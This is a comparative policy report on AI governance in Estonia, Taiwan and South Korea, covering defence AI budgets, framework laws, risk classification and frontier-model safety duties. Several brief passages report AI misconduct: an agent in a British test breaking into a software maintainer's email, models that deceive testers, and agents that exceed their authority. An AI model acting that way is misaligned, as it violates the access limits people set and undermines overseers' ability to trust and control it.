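The ministry promised to spend 30–50% of the annual research and development budget in its 2026–2035 defence plan on defence AI. The strategy does not give the size of the budget, but Breaking Defense's *Estonia pledges major investments in military AI* describes the budget as "admittedly modest".

The Estonian Ministry of Defence's four-year programme for military defence, *Sõjalise riigikaitse ja heidutuse programm 2026–2029* (2025), has no separate line for research and development in its financing table. The closest line, "defence industry and innovation", combines research with industrial policy and comes to €12.5 million in 2026. If all of it were research and development, the pledge would be worth between €3.8 million and €6.3 million a year.

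| Item in the 2026 defence programme | € million |
|---|---|
| Total | 2,397 |
| Ammunition | 465 |
| Specialised military equipment | 450 |
| Defence industry and innovation | 12.5 |
| 30–50% of the line above (illustration) | 3.8–6.3 |

These figures are not enough to work out the real sum. Part of the innovation line pays for industrial policy, which would make the pledge smaller, but the ministry may also fund research under other headings, such as equipment. Even so, the innovation line is about 0.5% of the total, and it stays at roughly €13 million a year until 2029 while total spending rises to €2.8 billion. On the illustrative figures, Estonia will spend at least 70 times as much on ammunition in 2026 as on developing military AI.

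The Estonian Ministry of Defence has been open about this order of priorities. Russian artillery and other conventional weapons caused a notable part of Ukraine's losses, so Estonia wants enough ammunition to hit an enemy from a distance. The ministry says ammunition accounts for 25% of the defence budget over the four years from 2026. AI is supposed to help find targets for the guns sooner.

The European Union helps pay for Estonia's military AI, although the EU's AI Act does not cover military AI. The Baltic Times' *Estonia to Support Defense Technology and AI Development with €15 Million* (2026) describes two projects with €14.9 million from the European Regional Development Fund, more than the ministry's whole budget line for innovation in 2026. One will build data infrastructure for defence AI and support new applications. The other will pay for laboratories and test sites for defence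 technology more generally.

### Why digital government did not carry over

Estonians can use every public service online, and their country hosts NATO's centre for cyber defence. But *Small State, Digital Giant* (Huismans, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a case study for the research institute RAND Europe, found that the success of digital government had not yet produced the same progress in the armed forces.

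Analysts offer several reasons for the Estonian military's slow adoption of new technology. Some think it is sceptical of such technology and has a weak internal structure for innovation. It is also a small force with little money, which leaves little room for failed experiments. The army had to fill basic gaps in air defence and ammunition before it could consider anything more advanced. The defence ministry also admits that few people in its institutions know much about AI.

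The first three explanations all rely on a 2023 study by Tomas Jermalavičius, an analyst at a Tallinn think tank. It came out before the AI strategy and the recent jump in defence spending. Microsoft, which sells software and cloud services to governments, commissioned the RAND project, although RAND kept editorial control. The budget supports the point about basic gaps. The claim that officers distrust technology is harder to check, and less certain now than it was in 2023.

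Estonia's defence companies have moved faster than its army. Huismans and colleagues report that 18 countries are testing or using a ground robot made by Milrem Robotics. Another company, Frankenburg Technologies, is developing anti-drone missiles that it says will be able to pick their own targets, and trials are planned in Ukraine. Close ties with Ukraine let such firms learn from combat and improve their products quickly.

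The case study also describes the best Estonian evidence for the idea that threatened states get used to planning for disasters. After large cyberattacks in 2007, apparently sponsored by Russia, Estonia expanded its cyber defences and set up a volunteer cyber unit. It later opened a "data embassy", a secure data centre in Luxembourg that holds copies of vital government data and could run critical services even if an enemy occupied Estonian cities.

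Few governments have prepared as concretely as Estonia for losing their own territory, but Estonia has not publicly prepared for AI risks in the same way. Neither the defence strategy nor the government's announcements of its newest civilian programme contain a plan for an AI system that its operators can no longer control. Estonia may plan more for cyberattacks and occupation because it has already experienced both and knows which country to expect them from.

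### From armoured vehicles to drones

Since the strategy came out, Estonia has acted most on the first of the strategy's five lines of action. In July 2025 the ministry planned a new command for future capabilities and innovation, mainly to coordinate the use of uncrewed and autonomous systems. By June 2026 the armed forces had a Force Transformation Command responsible for AI development, probably the same body under its final name. This command would presumably set the risk thresholds, if anyone does.

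Estonia has also shifted defence spending towards drones. According to DSEI's *Estonia unveils EUR10bn defence spending plan*, the ministry's July 2025 plan set aside up to €150 million over four years for drones, other uncrewed systems and defences against them. In 2026 the government went further. razomua.media's *€110 million and no new tank* reports that it will put at least 0.25% of GDP, or about €110 million, into drones and digital systems, and has frozen a €500 million purchase of combat vehicles.

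If the new figure is annual, as shares of GDP usually are, it is about three times the earlier average. Some of that increase may only reflect a wider definition, since the new total includes digital systems. But freezing the purchase of new infantry fighting vehicles was a real change, because a year earlier the ministry had listed replacing them among the large projects it needed to start. The army no longer looks especially sceptical of technology, since it is giving up armour for drones.

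On 30 June 2026 the Estonian Defence Forces signed a letter of intent with Finland's Ministry of Defence and NestAI, a European laboratory for defence AI. EDR Magazine's *Finland and Estonia launch cooperation on artificial intelligence research and development* (2026) reports that the partners will share knowledge, train people and develop systems together, starting with AI that adapts and learns, support for commanders, and uncrewed vehicles. The letter includes no financial commitments.

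Peter Sarlin, NestAI's chairman, said that European forces need AI systems that "continue to learn after deployment". Such systems could adapt to new Russian tactics, which in Ukraine change within weeks. They are also much harder to approve safely, because a system that has passed its tests may behave differently a month later. The partners promise that each country will keep "sovereign control" over its data and technology, but a country can have that control without knowing when a system has learned something dangerous.

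The strategy includes a commitment to review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by March 2027. That review would be a good time to explain what a risk threshold is and how often the army must retest a system that keeps learning.

### Eesti.ai and the civilian plans

Estonia's civilian AI policy began with a series of "Kratt" plans, named after a creature in Estonian folklore that a farmer builds from hay and old tools. The kratt works tirelessly, but turns on its owner if he runs out of jobs for it. The latest plan, *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026* from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, has a budget of €85 million. The defence ministry says the plan emphasises "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, better public services, computing power and an Estonian language model. It does not cover defence.

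In January 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal added a more ambitious programme, Eesti.ai. It aims to double the value of Estonians' work by 2035 and add 50% to GDP in ten years, according to the Estonian government's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* (2026). The main reason is demographic. Michal argued that with fewer people of working age, Estonia cannot keep taxes low without more technology. Estonian World's *Estonia bets on artificial intelligence to offset demographic decline* quotes him as saying that the open question is "how responsibly and effectively" people will use AI.

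The government's published accounts of Eesti.ai do not name loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The nearest thing is a June 2026 plan for "AI ID codes", digital identities for AI agents that act on behalf of people or companies. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes how an owner could let an agent read data but not change it, or make payments only up to a limit, and how officials could check afterwards who had authorised what. Michal said the point was to make life easier "without losing control and accountability".

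He meant control over everyday transactions, but the idea also helps somewhat with the larger problem. Limited permissions reduce the damage that a badly behaved agent can do, and a record of its actions makes it easier to catch. These measures would not have been enough to stop the agent in the British test that broke into a software maintainer's email, because an agent that steals a person's account does not need its own ID code.

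Responsibility for Eesti.ai is clearly assigned, but nobody involved has a published task of addressing catastrophic risk. Kirke Maar runs the programme from the Government Office, and an advisory council meets quarterly with the prime minister. Gołębiowska (2026), in *Eesti.ai*, describes 15 projects that the council approved in April, each with a ministry in charge. The programme favours projects that can show measurable results within six to twelve months, which research on keeping advanced AI under control would struggle to do.

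The Institute of the Estonian Language, a public body, tests large language models and ranks them by how well they use Estonian, their knowledge of the country's culture and their resistance to propaganda. The last criterion reflects a concern about security, and a small country could extend these tests to other dangers more cheaply than it could start from nothing.

The government had not published a total budget for Eesti.ai by May 2026. The sums announced so far are meant to get people and companies to use AI, and none is earmarked for safety research. Firms can apply for vouchers worth €20,000 and grants of up to €500,000. Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026) reports on a website meant to bring at least 100,000 people into workshops and other training.

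Eesti.ai places no binding duties on AI developers, which is unsurprising because the AI Act already does. The launch documents also contain no commitments to international safety work, where Estonia again relies mostly on the EU to represent it.

Sten Tamkivi, an investor on the council, has warned that in the longer run automation could shrink employment in the technology sector and reduce the income from taxes on labour. He also worries that the state could come to depend on a few highly paid AI specialists for much of its revenue. Both are serious fiscal problems, but neither involves AI failing to do as people ask.

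### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who was a founding engineer of Skype, is one of the best-known people to doubt that assumption. He later co-founded two organisations that work on catastrophic risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and he is a leading private funder of others. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor. Tallinn is also a major investor in the AI company Anthropic, although he fears the kind of models it builds.

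In December 2026 Jaan Tallinn told the BBC that AI could cause human extinction within a few years. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that he wants a moratorium on training further models, because they could start to improve themselves without human help, but would let people keep using existing ones. He also said that no government understood what might happen if AI development stayed unregulated. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) reports that he thought governments were becoming more aware of the danger but had done little about it.

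His own government's plans show little sign of these views. The Future of Life Institute's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, lists his past service on the Estonian president's academic advisory board and the European Commission's expert group on AI. These posts show that officials have sought his advice, but not that Estonia changed a policy because of it.

Even his connection with Eesti.ai is doubtful. Gołębiowska names him as one of six founding members of its council, but this is probably wrong. The government's launch announcement does not mention him, and ERR News' *Bolt founder Markus Villig to head up government's AI advisory council* lists five people: Villig, Tamkivi, Linnar Viik, Kaspar Korjus and Taavi Madiberk. Karen Burns, in *Five men and an algorithm*, also counted five when she criticised the council for having no women, ethicists, legal scholars or experienced AI researchers.

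After that criticism, the council gained a specialist in catastrophic risk, Risto Uuk, who leads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar and Sirli Männiksaar, the head of Ericsson Estonia, joined at the same time. The proposal for AI ID codes came after they joined, but no public record connects Uuk with it.

Uuk's influence on the EU's rules is better documented, though by his employer. The Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk* credits him with helping to shape the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models and systemic risk. Many other people worked on those provisions, and Uuk's part in them is not evidence that Tallinn personally influenced them. It is still the clearest link on record between an organisation Tallinn helped to found and the safety rules that apply in Estonia.

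## Taiwan: a framework AI law under military threat

Unlike Estonia, whose AI rules the EU writes, Taiwan belongs to no bloc that could write its rules. Its legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the law took effect on 14 January 2026. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* recommends the law to other governments. Nearly all of its 20 short articles are instructions to the government, so any country that copied them would still have to write the actual rules.

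### What the Act requires

The Act sets seven principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI: sustainable development that benefits people, respect for human autonomy, careful handling of personal data, secure and safe systems, openness about what AI produces, equal treatment, and accountability. The autonomy principle, which includes allowing human oversight, is the closest the Act comes to addressing the control of advanced AI. The security and safety principle calls for robust systems that can withstand attacks, but neither principle mentions catastrophic harm.

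The Act has no penalties. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) noted that it had no provisions on how to enforce its principles, and Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, conclude that it places no obligations on the private sector. Even the article on harm to life, property or national security requires the government, not companies, to avoid such uses of AI. A company that ignored all seven principles would not break this law, though it might break others. South Korea, by contrast, puts duties on developers.

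Two provisions could eventually affect companies. High-risk products must carry warnings, and the government must decide who is liable for high-risk uses and how victims get compensation. The liability provision does not cover research before a system is in use, unless the developer tests it in real conditions. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model without being subject to that provision.

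Where existing rules conflict, officials must interpret them in favour of new technology and services, as long as they respect the seven principles. Ministries have until January 2028 to bring their own rules into line.

Two bodies share the work, after a dispute over which should lead. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which funds research, began drafting the law in 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs took over in 2025, according to its *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, and the cabinet's bill gave it the coordinating role, as the law firm K&L Gates reported. But the opposition parties, which hold a majority in the legislature, made the NSTC the lead authority. The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) objected that basic laws do not normally name one.

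The NSTC now drafts the national guidelines, while the Ministry of Digital Affairs is in charge of the risk framework and testing methods. The authorities that already supervise sectors such as banking and health care set the rules for AI in those sectors. The ministry's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework* expects these authorities to write the "legally binding and directly enforceable" rules that the Act lacks.

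The National AI Strategy Special Committee, which the premier chairs, sits above them all. The Act ordered the cabinet to create it but gave no deadline, and two reports of the same announcement differ on when the government set it up. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026) wrote on 21 May that the cabinet "will establish" it, whereas Chung's *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee* (2026) reported that the cabinet had announced its establishment that day. The committee first met on 23 June, according to CNA's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026), so it seems reasonable to date its announcement to May and the start of its work to June.

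The committee must meet only once a year, with extra sessions in an emergency. Its first meeting focused on sovereign AI, with demonstration projects to start in education, health care, finance and the courts. According to SETN's *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議* (2026), Premier Cho Jung-tai said he wanted Taiwan, known for making the hardware behind other countries' innovation, to become a model of good uses of AI.

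### The risk framework

The digital ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, published on 7 July 2026, lists 20 types of risk in three groups: flaws in the AI system, problems in how people use it, and effects on society and the environment. Most are present harms such as bias, fraud and privacy breaches, but four are closely related to long-term AI risk.

| Type of risk | The ministry's description | Its examples of serious harm |
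|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that departs from human intentions | Badly set goals lead to results that are hard to correct | Systematic violations of personal dignity; damage to public ethics |
| Dangerous capabilities | Deception, manipulation, acquiring resources or developing new abilities; possible large-scale damage if misused or out of control | Help with obtaining controlled dangerous substances; industrial accidents; paralysed financial clearing; mass unrest or regional conflict |
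| Agents that exceed their authority | Agents drift from instructions, gain access they should not have, or set each other off | Entry into government or infrastructure systems; dangerous commands in factories; service failures that are hard to stop |
| Unbalanced competition | Companies or states rush out systems before testing them fully | Dependence on a few suppliers; supply interruptions |

The row on dangerous capabilities by itself touches on all three parts of long-term AI risk. The answer to the first of the five questions is therefore yes, more clearly than for the Israeli plans or anything Estonia wrote itself.

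The ministry's examples are weaker than its descriptions of the risks. For AI that pursues the wrong goals, it gives no example involving deaths or national security. For competition, it describes a race to deploy untested systems, but its examples are about supply chains. Much of the list closely resembles the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT published in 2024. Borrowing was sensible because the Act directed the ministry to follow international standards, but it means the more alarming entries may not reflect a Taiwanese judgement that these dangers are serious. The clearest local addition is "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to manipulate public debate and elections.

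The framework has four steps for sector authorities to follow. As an invented example, suppose an electricity company wants an AI agent, built on an American general-purpose model, to help balance supply and demand on the grid. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which oversees energy, would work through the steps like this:

1. **Take stock of the use.** Officials describe what the agent will do, what technology and data it relies on, where it will run, and who will build, operate or be affected by it.
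2. **Identify the risks.** They go through all 20 types and mark each "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Security flaws, excessive reliance on AI and agents exceeding their authority would probably get a "yes". Harm to artists' livelihoods would not apply.
3. **Assess the harm.** For each "yes", they ask whether the use could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. They must ignore existing safeguards at this point. An agent that could black out a city would count as high-risk even if the company had an excellent off switch. If officials can't tell, they must keep monitoring the use and reassess it later.
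4. **Respond.** Only now do they check whether existing rules are enough. They can add softer measures, such as industry guidelines, or stricter ones, such as prior approval, outside audits and activity logs. As a high-risk use, the agent would need warnings and clear rules on liability. If current technology could not control a serious danger, the ministry would have to restrict or ban the use under its own laws.

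The third step requires officials to assess danger before taking safeguards into account. This is good practice because it stops an agency from dismissing a risk on the strength of a safeguard that may fail. The fourth step, by contrast, favors adoption, because officials must also weigh the benefits they would lose by not adopting AI and answer on the form whether any new measure might hold back innovation.

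No one in this process has to examine the American model itself. If a bank and a hospital use the same model, three authorities will fill in separate forms, but none of them has to find out whether the model can deceive its testers. The framework has no threshold for training compute and no special category for the most capable models. It lists frontier risks but manages them by sector and use, which works better for a faulty product than for a model that is dangerous wherever it runs. Tseng and Cheng add in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that the framework does not directly bind anyone outside government.

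The legislature's own requests were about present harms. When it passed the Act, it gave ministries three months to report on AI's effects on human rights and on children. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* therefore covers equality, privacy, work and free expression.

### Testing models and paying for it

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened its Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center in December 2023 to test AI. According to a ministry evaluation guide, the centre consists of a committee that sets policy for the testing system and a group that reviews technical questions. The ministry planned tests in ten areas, including accuracy, safety, fairness, privacy and explainability.

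Meishi Journal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that the centre has tested 42 models, sorts risks into four levels and uses indicators of "Taiwan values". The interest in values is understandable, since many people in Taiwan could end up using Chinese models. But a model can describe Taiwan's democracy accurately and still help someone make a nerve agent, so these indicators don't measure the risk of catastrophic misuse. The centre could add tests for that risk to its existing procedure for receiving and assessing models, but it would need people with security clearances and knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

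The centre's staff and budget are not well documented. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *114年度施政績效報告* puts the whole ministry's 2025 budget at NT$10.5 billion (roughly US$330 million), of which the ministry spent NT$9.9 billion. That money also had to cover the AI industry, cybersecurity, fraud prevention and digital government, so the centre probably received only a small part of it.

The government's ten-year chip innovation programme, which began in 2024, has a planned budget of NT$300 billion. That averages NT$30 billion a year, almost three times the digital ministry's 2025 budget. A separate plan for ten AI infrastructure projects aims to generate NT$15 trillion of output by 2040. There is no comparable target for safety. The Act requires the government to budget generously for AI within its means but sets aside no share for evaluation.

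Some research money goes to related work. A call for proposals from the National Science and Technology Council lists safety, robustness and high autonomy among its research directions. Robustness research helps with control, as in Israel's TRUST.AI consortium, but it is usually meant to keep ordinary systems reliable.

### The defence budget and the fight over drones

The government has set aside far more for defence. The Ministry of National Defense's *Key Points of National Defense Policy* (2025) puts total planned spending for 2026 at NT$949.5 billion, or 3.32% of GDP. That share is well above SIPRI's figure of 2.1% for 2025, partly because it is for a later year and includes veterans' pensions and the coast guard.

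In November 2025 the cabinet asked for an extra NT$1.25 trillion (about US$40 billion) for defence over eight years. One of the seven spending categories was AI-assisted systems for command, communications and surveillance (Taipei Times, 2025). The defence ministry wanted a layered air defence network called the Taiwan Dome, or T-Dome, and planned to use AI to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. Lieutenant General Huang Wen-chi, the ministry's head of strategic planning, later told the cabinet that the forces needed to replace analogue systems with AI-enhanced ones (Taipei Times, 2026).

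The opposition Kuomintang and Taiwan People's Party passed a smaller package on 8 May 2026, after what Taiwan Security Monitor counted as 162 days of deadlock. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan passes U.S. arms bill with spending ceiling of US$24.8 billion* describes NT$300 billion for American weapons that Washington had already approved and NT$480 billion for a package it was expected to announce later. The broadcaster TVBS reports that the law left out the Taiwan Dome and money to develop a domestic drone industry. The Kuomintang's caucus whip said the party fully supported all American arms sales to Taiwan. The DPP complained that the law would weaken local industry and leave gaps in Taiwan's defences.

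Much of the rest of 2026 went into arguing about how to pay for the missing drones.

| Date | Measure | NT$ billion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Cabinet's special defence budget | 1,250 | Cut |
| May 2026 | Opposition's law for American weapons | 780 | Passed |
| June 2026 | Cabinet's bill for domestic drones, to 2031 | 210 | Opposition passed its own law |
| 14 August 2026 | Drone spending in the 2026 central budget | 63.4 | Passed |
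| 27 August 2026 | Opposition's drone law, over six years | 240 | Passed |
| September 2026 | Cabinet's request for drones and air defence | 145.7 | Sent to the legislature |

These sums can't be added together, because some are ceilings, some are actual budgets, and later proposals cover items from earlier ones. Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026) reports that lawmakers passed the central budget in August, after a record delay of 266 days, and left the drone money intact.

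The opposition's law has a higher spending ceiling than the cabinet's bill, but it normally limits spending to NT$40 billion a year. Analysts told Focus Taiwan (2026) that repeated annual negotiations could slow purchases. A factory owner deciding whether to build a production line would probably prefer the cabinet's version. Mark Zachary Taylor's theory applies only where a government worries more about foreign enemies than domestic rivals, and in Taipei the domestic rivalry was strong enough to delay weapons that both sides said they wanted.

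The share of this money meant for AI cannot be worked out. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. arms deals in special budget total NT$900 billion* reports that in January the deputy defence minister put American weapons at around NT$900 billion of the original request and Taiwanese ones at an estimated NT$300 billion, a split that does not separate out AI. In April the ministry released a redacted version of its spending plan. The Taipei Times (2026) listed programmes from it for artillery, missiles, air defence, drones, defences against drones, and ammunition, but none for AI command systems.

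The special procurement act of May 2026 is clearer. It covers howitzers, rocket launchers, anti-tank missiles, armed drones for attacking vehicles, and air defence systems that the United States might agree to sell. None of these is an AI command system. Some of the weapons surely contain software that could be called AI, but the act sets aside no separate money for it.

Military planners still expect to use AI with the new weapons. A budget document published by the Presidential Office describes AI-assisted decision systems that would analyse intelligence during an attempted landing and guide missiles, artillery and drones towards Chinese landing craft. For air defence, the planners want similar systems to work with Patriot missiles and Taiwan's own interceptors. They say the air defences would be more effective with weapons that Taiwan did not yet have.

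The cabinet's June drone bill would buy 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats designed to destroy themselves in an attack, according to The Online Citizen's *Executive Yuan approves NT$210 billion special bill to procure domestic drones* (2026). They would cost about US$31,500 each on average, though the larger ones would cost much more.

The published numbers do not show how many of the drones would be autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, and how many would have human pilots. There is a strong military reason to make some autonomous, because China would try to jam radio links in a war and a piloted drone that loses its link is nearly useless. Air defence creates similar pressure to rely on software, because a missile from the Chinese coast would arrive within minutes. An operator with so little time may simply accept what the software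 recommends. If the software mistook a Chinese exercise for an attack, accepting its recommendation could help start a war.

The risk framework does not deal with this problem, because it excludes military AI and leaves it to defence rules. The Act contains no such exclusion, and one of its articles requires the government to assess the risks whenever it uses AI in its work. On a plain reading, that would include the armed forces. It would be useful for the premier's committee to clarify whether the article applies to them.

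### The silicon shield

Taiwan's other claim to protection is its chip industry. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea in *Silicon Shield* (2001), arguing that the world's dependence on Taiwanese electronics would help deter a Chinese attack. President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy*. Taiwan now makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

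The argument is that China would hesitate to attack because a war would cut off chips its own factories need, and that the United States would be more likely to defend Taiwan because American companies could not replace TSMC for years. Both claims depend on leaders caring enough about the economic damage to change their decisions.

The assumption about China is doubtful. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is about territory and national identity, and long predates the chip industry. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it earned huge sums selling gas to Europe. Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade restrains a state only while its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose it, dependence can make war more attractive. Export controls already keep the best AI chips from China, so Beijing has less to lose from a halt in production than it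 once did.

The American part may weaken as well. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, and in March 2025 it raised its planned investment there to US$165 billion. If TSMC can make more of its advanced chips in America, the United States would lose less if Taiwan fell. This shift would take years, because the newest technology and most of the engineers are still in Taiwan.

Other critics worry that China might invade to seize the factories. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, so that Beijing could not capture them intact. Even intact factories might be of little use to China, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and software. The proposal also looks odd from Taiwan's perspective, because the government would be promising to destroy the island's most important industry when its people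 most needed help.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that if the most advanced models give the United States a decisive military advantage, and those models run on Taiwanese chips that China cannot buy, China has a reason to stop the chip factories from working. On this view, faster AI progress makes Taiwan more valuable to the United States and also more tempting for China to attack. AI progress could therefore lead to conflict even if no AI system malfunctions.

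Officials in Taipei have reasons to welcome rapid AI growth, which brings in orders, tax revenue and foreign attention. In September 2026 Cho said that Taiwan was playing a key role in the AI revolution and would remain central to the chip industry's growth, according to Focus Taiwan's *Premier highlights Taiwan's key role in global AI development* (2026). The moratorium on training new models that Jaan Tallinn wants would reduce demand for some of TSMC's most profitable products. People who believe in the silicon shield could also see such a moratorium as a threat to national security.

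That is a motive, but there is little evidence it has shaped Taiwan's AI rules. Neither the Act nor the risk framework mentions the chip industry. The shield also depends on how hard Taiwan is to replace, which slower growth in AI would not necessarily change. Very rapid growth could weaken the shield by giving the United States a stronger reason to build factories at home.

The motive also applies much more to some safety measures than to others. Tests for dangerous capabilities would cost TSMC almost nothing, while an international limit on training would reduce its sales. To enforce such a limit, however, governments would need to know who had bought large numbers of advanced chips. TSMC's production records would be among the best places to start, so Taiwan would have a valuable role even if AI development slowed.

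## South Korea: a law with duties for the most powerful AI models

Unlike Taiwan's AI law, South Korea's AI Basic Act places duties on companies, some of which apply only to developers of very powerful models. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024 with support from both main parties, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the Act promotes the AI industry. Lawmakers put that share at 80–90%, according to Lee (2026) in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The rest contains three sets of duties, and all three can apply to the same company.

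### Three sets of rules

The transparency rules require companies to tell users in advance when a service relies on "high-impact" AI or on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Companies must also label the output of generative systems. Deepfakes need a noticeable label, while other material can carry a hidden digital mark as long as users get one readable notice.

The law has separate rules for high-impact AI, meaning systems in areas such as energy, health care, transport, hiring and lending that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Companies must check before launch whether a system qualifies. Andrew Eichen, in an article for the privacy association IAPP, explains that it generally does not if a person with proper authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. Simply approving whatever the system recommends is not enough. Companies with high-impact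 systems need a risk plan, human supervision, protection for users and a way of explaining results.

The Act's sorting of AI by use resembles Taiwan's approach, but its safety rules for "high-performance" AI apply to the model itself, however people use it. These rules are the part of the Act that matters most for long-term AI risk.

### The safety duties

The Act leaves the details to a presidential decree, ministry notices and guidelines. A model falls under the safety rules only if it meets all of these conditions:

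1. Its training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOPs.
2. It uses state-of-the-art technology.
3. It could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights.

The duties fall on the company that trained the model. Another company can take them on if it substantially changes the model, for example by retraining at least a third of its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

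Developers must manage risks throughout the model's life. They look for risks by studying research and past incidents and by attacking their own model to find weaknesses. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then judges how severe and how likely each risk is, and updates its written assessment every quarter. Developers reduce the most serious risks first and repeat the assessment to check that their measures worked.

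These companies also need a dedicated team and a procedure for safety incidents. Eichen's examples include illegal outputs, leaks of personal data, and major malfunctions or loss of control. The company must report an incident to the Ministry of Science and ICT within 24 hours of learning about it, describe its first response within seven days, and explain how it resolved the problem within 15 days. The law firm Baker Botts described an earlier draft, from September 2025, that allowed seven days to report a serious incident.

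The developer must send the ministry its safety documents within three months of establishing that its model meets the conditions. It must send an update within a month if a change makes the model riskier or new dangers emerge.

South Korea therefore names loss of control only as one example of an incident, in guidelines that are not legally binding. Developers must look for risks that include misuse, but Eichen's summary does not single out biological or chemical weapons. The EU's code of practice is more explicit about both loss of control and misuse.

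The fines are small. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the ministry will first order a company to correct a problem, and will fine it only if it ignores the order, by at most 30 million won (about US$20,000). According to the law firm Cooley, the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. Losing access to the Korean market would cost a large developer far more than the fine, but a foreign company that defied the order and kept its service running would still be fined at most 30 million won. The EU's maximum fine for such developers is hundreds of times higher.

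The Act does not cover AI used solely for national defence or security.

### Which models cross the line

Developers can estimate training compute from theory, from statistics or from the logs of the machines they used. The usual theoretical estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and roughly four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate counts only these "active" parameters.

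| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOPs) | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, smaller | 500 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Invented model, larger | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| SK Telecom's A.X K1 | 33 billion | About 10 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |

South Korea would exempt the smaller invented model, but the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, because the EU threshold is ten times lower. The model could still cross the Korean threshold later, because the decree counts cumulative compute, which should include the long reinforcement learning that many developers now add after the first stage of training. That extra training would have to use more compute than the original training did, though.

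The law's threshold is a total number of operations, however long they take. Several accounts of the law, including a translated ministry press release, wrongly describe it as operations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed.

A.X K1, which SK Telecom built for the government's sovereign AI programme, was one of the largest Korean models at the start of 2026. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only a few of them at a time. Its estimated compute is about one-fiftieth of the threshold, and no Korean model is known to have come close to that threshold.

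Foreign models are harder to judge. Jie reports that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. But the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, five times the threshold. The officials must have doubted such estimates or decided that the model failed one of the other conditions. Grok 4 was clearly close to the state of the art, so the decision probably depended on the condition on widespread effects, which leaves the ministry the most room for judgement.

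That position has become less plausible with the models released since. When Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote in September about the countries that lead in AI, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos as examples of what those countries have built. It described GPT-6 Astra as a model people call the first case of AGI, and Claude Mythos as one that worries people because it could be used in cyberattacks. If any models could have widespread effects on safety, these could, but the ministry is not known to have named any model that its safety rules cover.

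### How weak is the law?

Kyoungsic Min, writing about the September 2025 draft of the decree in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argued that the government had made the Act largely symbolic. Ministry documents stated that a grace period for fines was meant to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The compute threshold was so high that very few models would ever reach it. The government had also added "Strategy" to the name of the National AI Committee, which supervises AI policy under the Act. Min took this as a sign that economic growth had replaced oversight as the committee's purpose.

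The grace period is a serious weakness. It runs until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it. During this time the ministry generally will not investigate or fine companies. The US Commercial Service's *South Korea AI Basic Act* mentions an exception for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. This helps after a disaster, but the safety rules are meant to make developers find dangers before anyone gets hurt. The duties themselves did start in January, as lawyer Lee Geun-woo's column 정 (2026), *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* stresses, but reckless companies have little reason to comply during the grace period, even though cautious ones will.

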